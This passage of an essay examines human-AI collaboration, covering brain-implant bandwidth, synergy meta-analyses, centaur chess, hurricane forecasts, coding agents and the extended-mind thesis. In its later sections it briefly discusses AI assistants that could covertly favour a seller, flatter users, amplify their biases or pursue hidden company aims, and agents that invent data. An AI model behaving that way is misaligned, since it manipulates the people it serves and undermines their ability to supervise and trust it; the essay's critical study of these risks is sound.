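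Altman's argument requires the connection to give both sides shared interests, even if it doesn't need to be fast. His own example of the phone counts against this, because a phone can be with someone all day while the companies behind its apps profit from distracting her. A closer link might give an AI system more influence over what a person wants without making it care about her.

### The bandwidth argument

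Musk's argument depends on whether people's fingers are what limits them. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tested this by estimating how much information people handle in various activities, in bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter that the rate is roughly the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

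A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five letters a word is ten letters a second. Because English is so predictable, each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. How hard she hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

To see whether movement was the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks in which people mostly take information in. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Other activities gave these rates:

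| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore a rough order of magnitude, and the results depend partly on the method. But the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so a factor of four or five hardly changes the gap between the two. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They think people feel held back because they could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistake this for an ability to do them all at once.

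Critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that including the unconscious control of standing and walking would raise it enormously, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Angle likewise argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that posture alone needs far more than 10 bits per second. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs an implant company, Paradromics, but the point is sound and matters to designers of artificial limbs. It gives less support to Musk's argument, because the analyst doesn't need to send her agents information about her posture.

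A better reply is that all these figures come from what people managed to do in a task, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that never shows up in behaviour. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) leaves open how fast any such stream is, but doubts that it is thousands of times faster than speech, since the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed.

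The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised related objections in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Neuralink existed. He accepted that implants could help disabled people, but thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding in the brain. The eyes already deliver information faster than a person can make sense of it. To use faster input, a person would need to upgrade the parts of the brain that interpret it, which is most of the brain. Bostrom concluded that this upgrade would amount to building an artificial general intelligence. He also noted that each brain represents ideas in its own way, so nobody can simply copy a thought from one brain to another.

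### Speed and judgment

A faster channel can carry a decision sooner without helping anyone make it. The analyst may take an hour to decide whether to approve or reject the bus report, but her answer carries at most one bit, which even a channel of 10 bits per second could send in a tenth of a second.

She would gain little from a neural link, according to the earlier estimate of how many agents she can run. She spent only 4 of the 16 minutes of each contact giving instructions. Cutting those 4 minutes to zero would raise the number of agents she could run from 2.3 to 2.7, and even that assumes she spent none of the 4 minutes deciding what she wanted.

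Jiang separates how much brain activity a device can record, how much of it software can interpret, and how much the person confirms as something she means to express. More electrodes improve the recording directly, but they don't make her form or confirm goals faster. People can already accomplish a lot with a few bits. A skilled player decides to turn one face of a Rubik's cube, and practised movements carry out the turn. Choosing one of four continuations in Loom takes two bits, and the model turns them into a paragraph.

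The need for confirmation is clearest in the case of Conduit, a startup that hopes to avoid it. Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026), who joined the company, imagines a morning in 2027. She glances at a chart and feels confused by its labels. Software interprets the last ten seconds of her thoughts and instructs an AI agent to relabel the chart. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the agent starts preparing material for it.

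That would be convenient for chart labels. But people often consider actions that they then reject. The analyst may briefly wonder whether to drop the hill routes from the report, and if the software sends that thought, an agent could start rewriting the report before she has decided. Inhibition, one of the main components of executive function, would come too late. If the software instead asks her to confirm an instruction every ten seconds, and each confirmation takes four seconds, she will spend 24 minutes of every hour confirming.

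Jiang accepts that prediction can save some of these steps, as it does when a phone suggests the next word. He also expects interfaces to speed up some kinds of learning, but not to install skills. A pianist's technique depends on her own hands and on years of correcting errors, so copying her brain activity into someone else wouldn't make him a pianist. He leaves open whether an interface could transfer purely factual knowledge. Even if it could, a list of battery prices might not give the analyst her sense of which prices to doubt.

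An interface might improve her judgment more by slowing her down. Jiang lists fatigue among the states that brain recordings can reveal. Software that detected it could delay risky approvals until she had rested, which would reduce the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The software would also record her attention throughout the working day, and her employer might want to see that record.

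## Whether people with AI outperform either alone

Suppose the analyst and an AI each fill in the same 100 bus prices. She gets 80 right, the AI gets 90, and together they get 86. The AI has *augmented* her, because she does better with it than without it. But there is no *synergy*, which requires the pair to beat the better of the two, and the company would get a more accurate table from the AI alone.

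Licklider hoped for synergy, and people who recommend partnership with AI usually have it in mind too. A study can detect synergy only if it also tests the AI alone, and many don't, including the one in which an AI called on people to help plan trips.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 effects to compare. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted every difference into standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' g.

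People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 below the better of the two, and the result varied greatly with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
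| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although it differed statistically significantly from the loss on decision tasks. The analysis also leaves out work that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a partnership might help most.

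Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 of the effects included a test of the AI alone, and in these, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better, the person or the AI alone. Newer AI hasn't produced synergy on average, but the margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so this doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear, so few of the experiments could have used the models of late 2026.

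AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked more. The agents largely agreed, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can make similar mistakes.

The new analysis also found that pairs did better, by both standards, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024 the researchers found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. The new finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, but there is a simple reason to expect it.

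### Different errors, and knowing whom to trust

The analyst and the AI together got 86 of 100 prices right, and poorly chosen overrides are enough to explain this score. Suppose she overrides the AI on 40 prices without any sense of where it is wrong. The AI gets 54 of the other 60 right, and she gets 32 of her 40. Each override replaces a 90% chance of a correct price with an 80% chance.

To get more than 90 prices right together, the analyst and the AI must make different errors. If their errors are independent, both are right about 72 prices, only the AI is right about 18, only the analyst is right about 8, and both are wrong about 2. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get about 98 right. But if the analyst is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, nobody could get more than 90 right by choosing between their answers.

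Someone must also be able to tell whose answer to trust. If their errors are independent, only one of them is right on 26 of the prices. Always trusting the AI gets 18 of these right, so she has to choose correctly more than 69% of the time to do better. If a better AI gets 98 prices right while she stays at 80, that threshold rises to 92%, and even perfect choices would add fewer than two correct prices.

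Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference this makes, in which participants did several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The last two columns of the table are calculations that assume the person's errors and the AI's are independent. They cover only cases in which the person or the AI was right, but not both.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair | Correct choices needed to beat the better | Correct choices made |
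|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 61% | 86% |

On the hotel reviews, people chose better than chance but still made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are weaker than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so this would explain why pairs did so badly when the AI was stronger.

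Automation bias, or accepting the AI's answer even when it is wrong, would have prevented the loss on the hotel reviews. But a person who always accepts the AI's answer adds nothing to it, and on the birds she would have lost her own advantage.

Dividing the work in advance avoids the need to judge every answer. Suppose 60 of the prices are in standard tenders, where the AI is right 95% of the time and the analyst 80%. The other 40 are in letters from suppliers she knows, where the AI is right 60% of the time and she is right 85%. Working alone, the AI would get 81 right and she would get 82. If each takes the kind of document they are better at, together they get 91. She only has to know which kinds of document the AI often gets wrong, which is much easier than spotting each wrong price. Dividing the work this way stops helping when the AI becomes better at both kinds.

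### Chess

In "freestyle" or "centaur" chess, players may consult chess programs, called engines, during the game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle players from 2005 to 2008, the best years of centaur chess, with a nearly equal number by engines alone. A later engine, Stockfish 4, graded the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines on two measures of how serious the mistakes were.

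In human-engine chess teams, the person usually contributed by deciding which engine to believe when engines disagreed, and seldom by playing better chess, according to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Engines then became so strong that this choice no longer helped. More recently, engines that work on different principles have made the choice matter again, but a program now makes it.

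People kept an edge for longer in correspondence chess, where players have far more time and may also use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, explains how he used to win. For a 2017 game against the Russian champion, he prepared a new twelfth move that seemed to lose a piece. People and engines had overlooked it for that reason, but deep engine analysis confirmed that it worked. Engines of the time searched possible moves by brute force and could miss a benefit that came after the point where they stopped searching.

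Edwards says engines using neural networks changed this within about two years. Players also have databases of millions of games and tables that give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He thought people's main remaining hope was slow manoeuvring, with plans too long for an engine to calculate. In one game he spent dozens of moves coaxing his opponent's pawn forward. He had to abandon the plan because it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game ended in a draw.

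Draws have since become the usual result. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that 54% of the games in the 34th correspondence chess world final had finished, all of them drawn. This doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing, since both sides have a person and an engine. *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively suggests that people help by telling the engine which openings to analyse. A direct test would match a champion and an engine against the same engine alone, on an equally fast computer.

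### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict its position and strength up to five days ahead. They consult models that solve the equations of the atmosphere, models that learn from past weather, and consensus models that combine the others' forecasts.

Combining forecasts can help even if nobody knows which one to trust. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far east and another puts it 40 miles too far west, their average is only 10 miles off. If both are too far east by those distances, the average is 50 miles off, which is worse than the better model. So here too, it helps when the models make different types of errors, and the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that AI and physics-based models do.

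The center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Its review of that season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), found that the official forecasts of storms' paths beat almost every model. The exception was Google DeepMind's AI model, which was slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead in the Atlantic and also beat them from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific. For storms' paths, these figures contradict Hogsett's statement in the Q&A that the official forecast surpasses any individual model.

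DeepMind's hurricane model kept its lead in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that up to 6 September the model predicted paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The average official error at that range in the Atlantic was 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% improvement would be about 49 nautical miles. On storm strength, DeepMind's model only matched the forecasters, and a consensus model that corrects other models' biases did best. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model was still ahead on paths in October, after Hurricane Isaias struck Florida.

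The forecasters can see DeepMind's predictions before they issue their own, so the official forecast is the work of people with AI. Their average error in predicting storms' paths would have been smaller if they had copied DeepMind's predictions.

Forecasters give up some of this accuracy on purpose. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steady forecast. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Average error doesn't measure the value of steadiness. Still, a program could smooth DeepMind's path by averaging successive runs, so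 steadiness alone is a weak reason to have a person adjust the forecast.

The evidence favors human forecasters more when storms strengthen very quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues looked at storms from 2023 to 2025 whose winds increased by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The official forecasts correctly predicted more of these episodes than the models did, and still scored better after a penalty for false alarms. But DeepMind's model was available for only part of the 2025 season, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether people still outperform it.

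Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, argues in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists matter more than ever. They use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which he says an algorithm doesn't do. They also check the data that train and feed the AI models, as Lowry notes in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Both jobs are separate from predicting the storm's path, so people can be valuable at them even if they should leave that prediction to DeepMind. The division of labour that helps in experiments may be emerging here by itself.

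### Much more code, slightly more software

A forecast is a single task with a clear score, but most work passes through several stages, and AI may speed up one of them far more than the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI too.

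Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone) increased their output by these amounts:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to *weak links*, the stages where people still have to review changes and prepare the release (the version the developer packages for people to use). With extra code, reviewers have more to check in the same amount of time.

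They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, just as a bus company with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh bus. At 0.25, if code and human effort start out equally important in a single stage, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises that stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

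Human bottlenecks probably don't explain the whole gap. An agent may write 500 lines where a person would have written 50, which adds code but nothing more to release. Customer demand is also a limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 study of public software, also finds more activity but can't establish how much of it became usable software.

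People now do the work at the weak links, but they don't necessarily have to. If agents learn to review code reliably, releases may catch up with commits, and developers will have less to do. For now, a company that wants more software has more to gain from reviewing code better than from writing it faster.

### Who succeeds with coding agents

If human-AI pairs do well only when someone can tell whose answer to trust, people who know a subject should get more out of an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

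A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that particular task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script must apply to her accounts and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. A session counted as a *verified success* if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

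Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

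Expertise made the biggest difference when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of the troubled sessions that Anthropic tracked, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. We would expect this if expertise helps people notice that the agent is wrong and redirect it.

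The comparison adjusts for the kind of task, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. But the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the adjustments can't correct for that. One of its signs of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

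Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research by Daniotti and colleagues in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

Neither study tested the agent without a person, so both concern augmentation. They suggest that the analyst's knowledge of buses will help her more than a programming course would, at least while agents make mistakes she can recognise.

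## Whether a person and an AI can form one mind

Experiments on synergy treat the person and the AI as two workers and compare their scores. Some philosophers think it can be wrong to count them as two. They argue that if the analyst relies on a device closely enough, it may be part of her mind, and testing her without it would be like testing her without some of her memory. This is the *extended mind* thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind and not only aids to it.

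### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that using a tool outside the head can be part of thinking. Their example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers compare this with an imagined player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think we would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since its position outside the skull matters only if we have already assumed that the mind ends there.

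Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the *parity principle*. If something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

The best-known example applies the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

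Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address. They reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything he does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there, so he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

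Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. *Availability.* The notebook is always part of his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. *Ready use.* He can get the information without difficulty.
3. *Trust.* He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. *Past endorsement.* He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

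Clark and Chalmers are less sure about past endorsement, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

### The pencil and the telephone

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a thing can interact closely with a mind without being part of it. They call the mistake of assuming otherwise the "coupling-constitution fallacy". Clark's reasoning, they suggest, would imply that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The analyst's thinking depends on her heart, for example, but nobody counts her heart as part of her mind. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa add that supporters of the extended mind thesis pay too little attention to what distinguishes thinking from other processes.

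Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) and elsewhere. The blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010) quotes him as finding it "almost unintelligible" to call a single part of a thinking system cognitive, whether a pencil or a neuron. Neither a pencil nor a neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4, but a mind can consist of parts that don't think. Psychologists also hope to use this idea to explain the mind without a homunculus, a little thinker inside the head.

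This answers the objection about the pencil but not the one about the heart, since Clark still needs a way to tell parts of a mind from things that merely keep it going. The four conditions help, because Otto's notebook guides his actions through the information in it, and his heart contains no such information. Opponents can still argue that ink marks have meaning only because people agreed on a language, while brain states have meaning by themselves. The disagreement is then about whether anything that plays the same role as a belief is a belief, and no experiment on the analyst and her AI could settle that.

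It has also made little difference to research. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind* quotes the researcher Brooke-Wilson as saying that very few people model notebooks as extensions of their owners' minds. Another researcher, Julian Jara-Ettinger of Yale, suggests looking at what happens when someone takes the tool away. But a short-sighted analyst can't read a tender without her glasses, and few people would call them part of her mind.

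Other critics worry that the thesis counts too much as part of a person's mind. The analyst's telephone can tell her the population of almost any town within seconds. If availability, ready use and trust were enough, she would already believe the population of towns she has never heard of. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several conditions unless someone was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That was reasonable in 1998, but a great many people now fit that description. Past endorsement still excludes the towns, because she never accepted those figures. This condition, which Clark and Chalmers trusted least, is now the main limit on what counts as part of her mind.

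### Four possible parts of the analyst's mind

Suppose the analyst keeps a notebook where she has written the battery price from every tender she has read. She also coordinates six agents, employs a human assistant, and uses a chat assistant that remembers facts about her. The conditions give different results for each of these, and the result for the chat assistant also depends on what she asks it.

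| | Availability | Ready use | Trust | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chat assistant, facts she told it | While she subscribes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Chat assistant, new answers | While she subscribes | Yes | Often, perhaps unwisely | No |
| Six agents | During the job | Only after opening files | No, she has to check | Only her own brief |
| Human assistant | In working hours | Yes, by asking | On some subjects | Only what she asked him to remember |

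The notebook passes for the same reasons as Otto's, provided she consults it whenever she needs a price. The chat assistant's memory can come close. If she told the assistant in March that this client counts chargers as part of the cost, and it applies that fact in June, its memory is working as the notebook does. But the assistant may also infer from her questions that she likes cautious estimates and write accordingly, even though she never accepted that inference and may not know about it.

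New answers differ more from a notebook entry. When she asks how long a bus battery lasts, the assistant composes an answer on the spot, so she can't have already endorsed it. If we drop past endorsement as a condition, the case for counting the answer as part of her mind depends on her trust in the assistant, and people's trust in AI isn't very discriminating. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant while answering questions. Compared with people who had no AI, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

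If those effects stayed the same however often the AI was right, relying on it would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. Automatic trust can therefore be worthwhile overall, and it also satisfies Clark and Chalmers's condition, but it leaves the analyst no way to notice wrong answers.

Suppose an overnight update changes the assistant's answer for battery life from 12 years to 15. If its answers were the analyst's beliefs, she would have changed her mind without learning anything. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and deliberately leave the question open. Tampering with a notebook is rare, but companies often update AI models. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as an extra condition for cases involving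 AI. Otto can maintain his notebook himself, but the analyst can't keep an old model running after its owner withdraws it.

None of the four conditions concerns ownership, perhaps because nobody else has much to gain from Otto's notebook. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) reports Haraldsen's argument that older aids to thought, such as memory techniques, served their users' goals, while many digital systems also serve a company's interests. A seller could have the assistant favour one battery maker. Its answers would be as quick and fluent as before, so she would have no obvious reason to trust them less.

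The six agents are the weakest candidates for forming one mind with the analyst. She first sees their output when they deliver it, and she is supposed to doubt it because an extraction agent might, for example, invent a battery price.

A human assistant could plausibly be part of another person's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that someone's beliefs could be partly in a secretary, an accountant or a spouse. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell to recognise people in crowded hotel lobbies. Nell also had her own mind, and Wooden presumably didn't automatically accept everything else she said. So a thing can be part of someone's mind for one purpose and a separate agent for the rest.

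### Rival accounts of thinking with AI

Clark remains optimistic about closer connections with machines. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he responds to fears about the technology by arguing that it is people's "basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI.

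If he is right, it is a mistake to object to AI simply because it mixes human thought with something artificial, since writing did that long ago. But the analyst still can't tell from his point which mixtures are good for her. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that comparisons with calculators and search engines work for calculation and looking things up, but are misleading when a language model combines evidence into an argument. A person who hands over that work can skip the effort that would have taught her to reason about the subject. The gap that Liu and colleagues found between asking for answers and asking for hints fits this worry.

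In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) think that AI that generates new content needs its own concept. They start with someone struggling to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word and finishes the sentence. *Midtended cognition*, a name that combines "intended" and "extended", happens when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of having made it herself.

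They describe such collaboration along two dimensions. *Width* is how much context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read and written. *Depth* is how finely the system's contributions mix with the person's. At the shallow end, the two exchange finished texts or whole paragraphs, as in a conversation. In midtended cognition, their contributions mix at the level of words or even letters, and at the deepest level the system would connect to the person's neurons.

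This adds to the idea of the extended mind by explaining why a smooth connection can mislead the user. When Otto uses his notebook without noticing it, the notebook serves his purposes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast this with a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's swing even though she may feel completely in control. They also imagine glasses that whisper the name of a wine just as the wearer hesitates over her order, because the winemaker has paid for the suggestion. The wine suits her taste and the meal, so it feels like her own choice.

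Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's concept of midtended cognition fits the autocomplete in the analyst's word processor much better than it fits her six agents, which deliver finished files and so are only shallowly integrated with her thinking. In 2024 the two thought that AI might be reaching a plateau, which would have limited the spread of midtended cognition. The models have since improved enormously, but much of the improvement has gone into agents that need fewer exchanges with a person.

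The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, analytical thinking (System 2). In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) propose that AI forms a layer beneath both, System 0, which selects and arranges information before either starts working on it. If a search page opens with an AI summary of bus prices, the analyst's first hunch about the prices depends on what the summary included. In *System 0* (2025), Chiriatti and colleagues argue that AI meets key conditions for being an extension of the mind, including reliability and trust. They see a paradox in this, because an AI that flatters its users or amplifies their biases may narrow their thinking while it adds to their abilities.

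*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) goes further and warns of "cognitive colonization", in which an AI becomes part of how a person thinks while pursuing company-set aims that the person can't see and wouldn't endorse on reflection. The idea is theoretical, but the paper proposes signs of it, one of which is that the AI's influence persists after the AI is removed. It cites an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI, then repeated its bias when they worked without it.

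The experiment shows that AI can teach people bad habits, but it doesn't show that the AI was part of their minds. Students of a biased teacher also keep the bias, and nobody thinks the teacher is part of them. If the AI had been the part of the mind that held the bias, removing the AI should have removed the bias. Ganapini and colleagues mention GPS users who become disoriented when the app is unavailable. These users are better evidence for the theory, though they may simply have lost a skill.

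Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, propose *cognitive co-regulation* as a way to make AI safe. They argue that supervisory control breaks down once an AI starts changing the mental strategies people use to supervise it. They want designers to treat the person and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other. The person keeps the goals and value judgments, and the AI contributes pattern recognition, fast synthesis and the exploration of alternatives.

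This usefully draws attention to how the analyst changes as she works with AI, which a test of the AI alone would miss. The claim that co-regulation should replace supervision is much weaker. Gutoreva and colleagues use agents as their main example of supervision failing, but acknowledge that their ideas come mainly from chat systems and may not apply to agents that work for long periods. Nobody has validated the framework. A supervisor would also ask for many of their remedies, such as making the AI justify its answers and signal uncertainty.

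Co-regulation is also hard to measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using *mutual information*, which is how much one party's decisions help predict the other's, but an analyst who copied every answer from the AI could score very highly. They also suggest measuring how far her conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. That would expose the copying, but it wouldn't show whether she had good reasons for departing from them.

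Educational researchers use "co-regulation" for the help that a more capable partner, such as a teacher, gives to someone who can't yet manage their own learning. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) argues that generative AI doesn't qualify as such a partner, because it can't take responsibility for the process or adjust its help to the learner's development. The paper calls AI a "conditional scaffold" instead, and leaves evaluation to people.

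### Whether anyone can supervise part of her own mind

A coordinator has to treat her agents' output as possibly wrong, while Clark and Chalmers's trust condition requires her to accept it automatically. The analyst can't do both with the same battery price at once. An AI's need for supervision therefore counts against its being part of her mind, because if it were part of her mind, there would seem to be no other agent for her to supervise.

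Ganapini and colleagues use a version of this argument against Shaw and Nave, who describe AI as a "System 3" of the mind but also say that people "surrender" to it. The objection is that people can surrender only to something outside themselves. Ganapini and colleagues recognise that their own theory faces a similar difficulty, since it describes AI as both a part of the person and a threat to her. They answer that people already need to watch parts of themselves. System 1, for example, produces prejudices that a person would reject on reflection, and we tell her to correct them without concluding that they belong to someone else.

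This answer is good but incomplete. Executive function includes suppressing one's own habits, so needing correction doesn't by itself exclude something from the mind. But the analyst treats her memory and her agents differently. She uses a price she remembers unless something makes her doubt it, whereas she should have some evidence that a price from the extraction agent is right before she uses it. The more her normal use of an AI resembles her use of memory, the better a candidate the AI is for being part of her mind.

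That makes the boundary a matter of degree, and it can move. If the agent's prices prove correct for a year, she may reasonably stop checking most of them, and she then relies on the agent much as she relies on her memory. But her trust is based on her experience with last year's model, and she will keep trusting the agent out of habit even if an update makes it worse.

The analyst's mind can extend to some components while she supervises others. Her notebook and the facts she stored in the chat assistant can be part of her mind, while the six agents remain outside it. Information from an agent can also become part of her mind. Suppose the extraction agent reports a battery price, and she opens the tender, confirms the figure and writes it in her notebook. By checking the price, she has consciously endorsed it, as Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition requires, and it can now function as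 one of her memories. If she approves 40 prices without reading them, the file may look the same, but she hasn't endorsed any of the prices.

Some of the extended parts may even do the supervising. Suppose the analyst writes her Monday intention, to check that all the prices are from the same year, on a list that she consults before approving any table. The list then holds it until Tuesday, which is the job that the patients in the errands study couldn't do in their heads. In that case the coordinator is the analyst together with her list, and the agents are still separate from her. (Who is responsible for what such an extended coordinator does is a further question.)

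An AI that sorts the agents' requests could take over more of this work than a list can, but she would have to supervise it as a seventh agent. The list doesn't need this supervision because she wrote every item herself and it doesn't change from day to day.

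## Whether the coordinator is the author of what AI agents do

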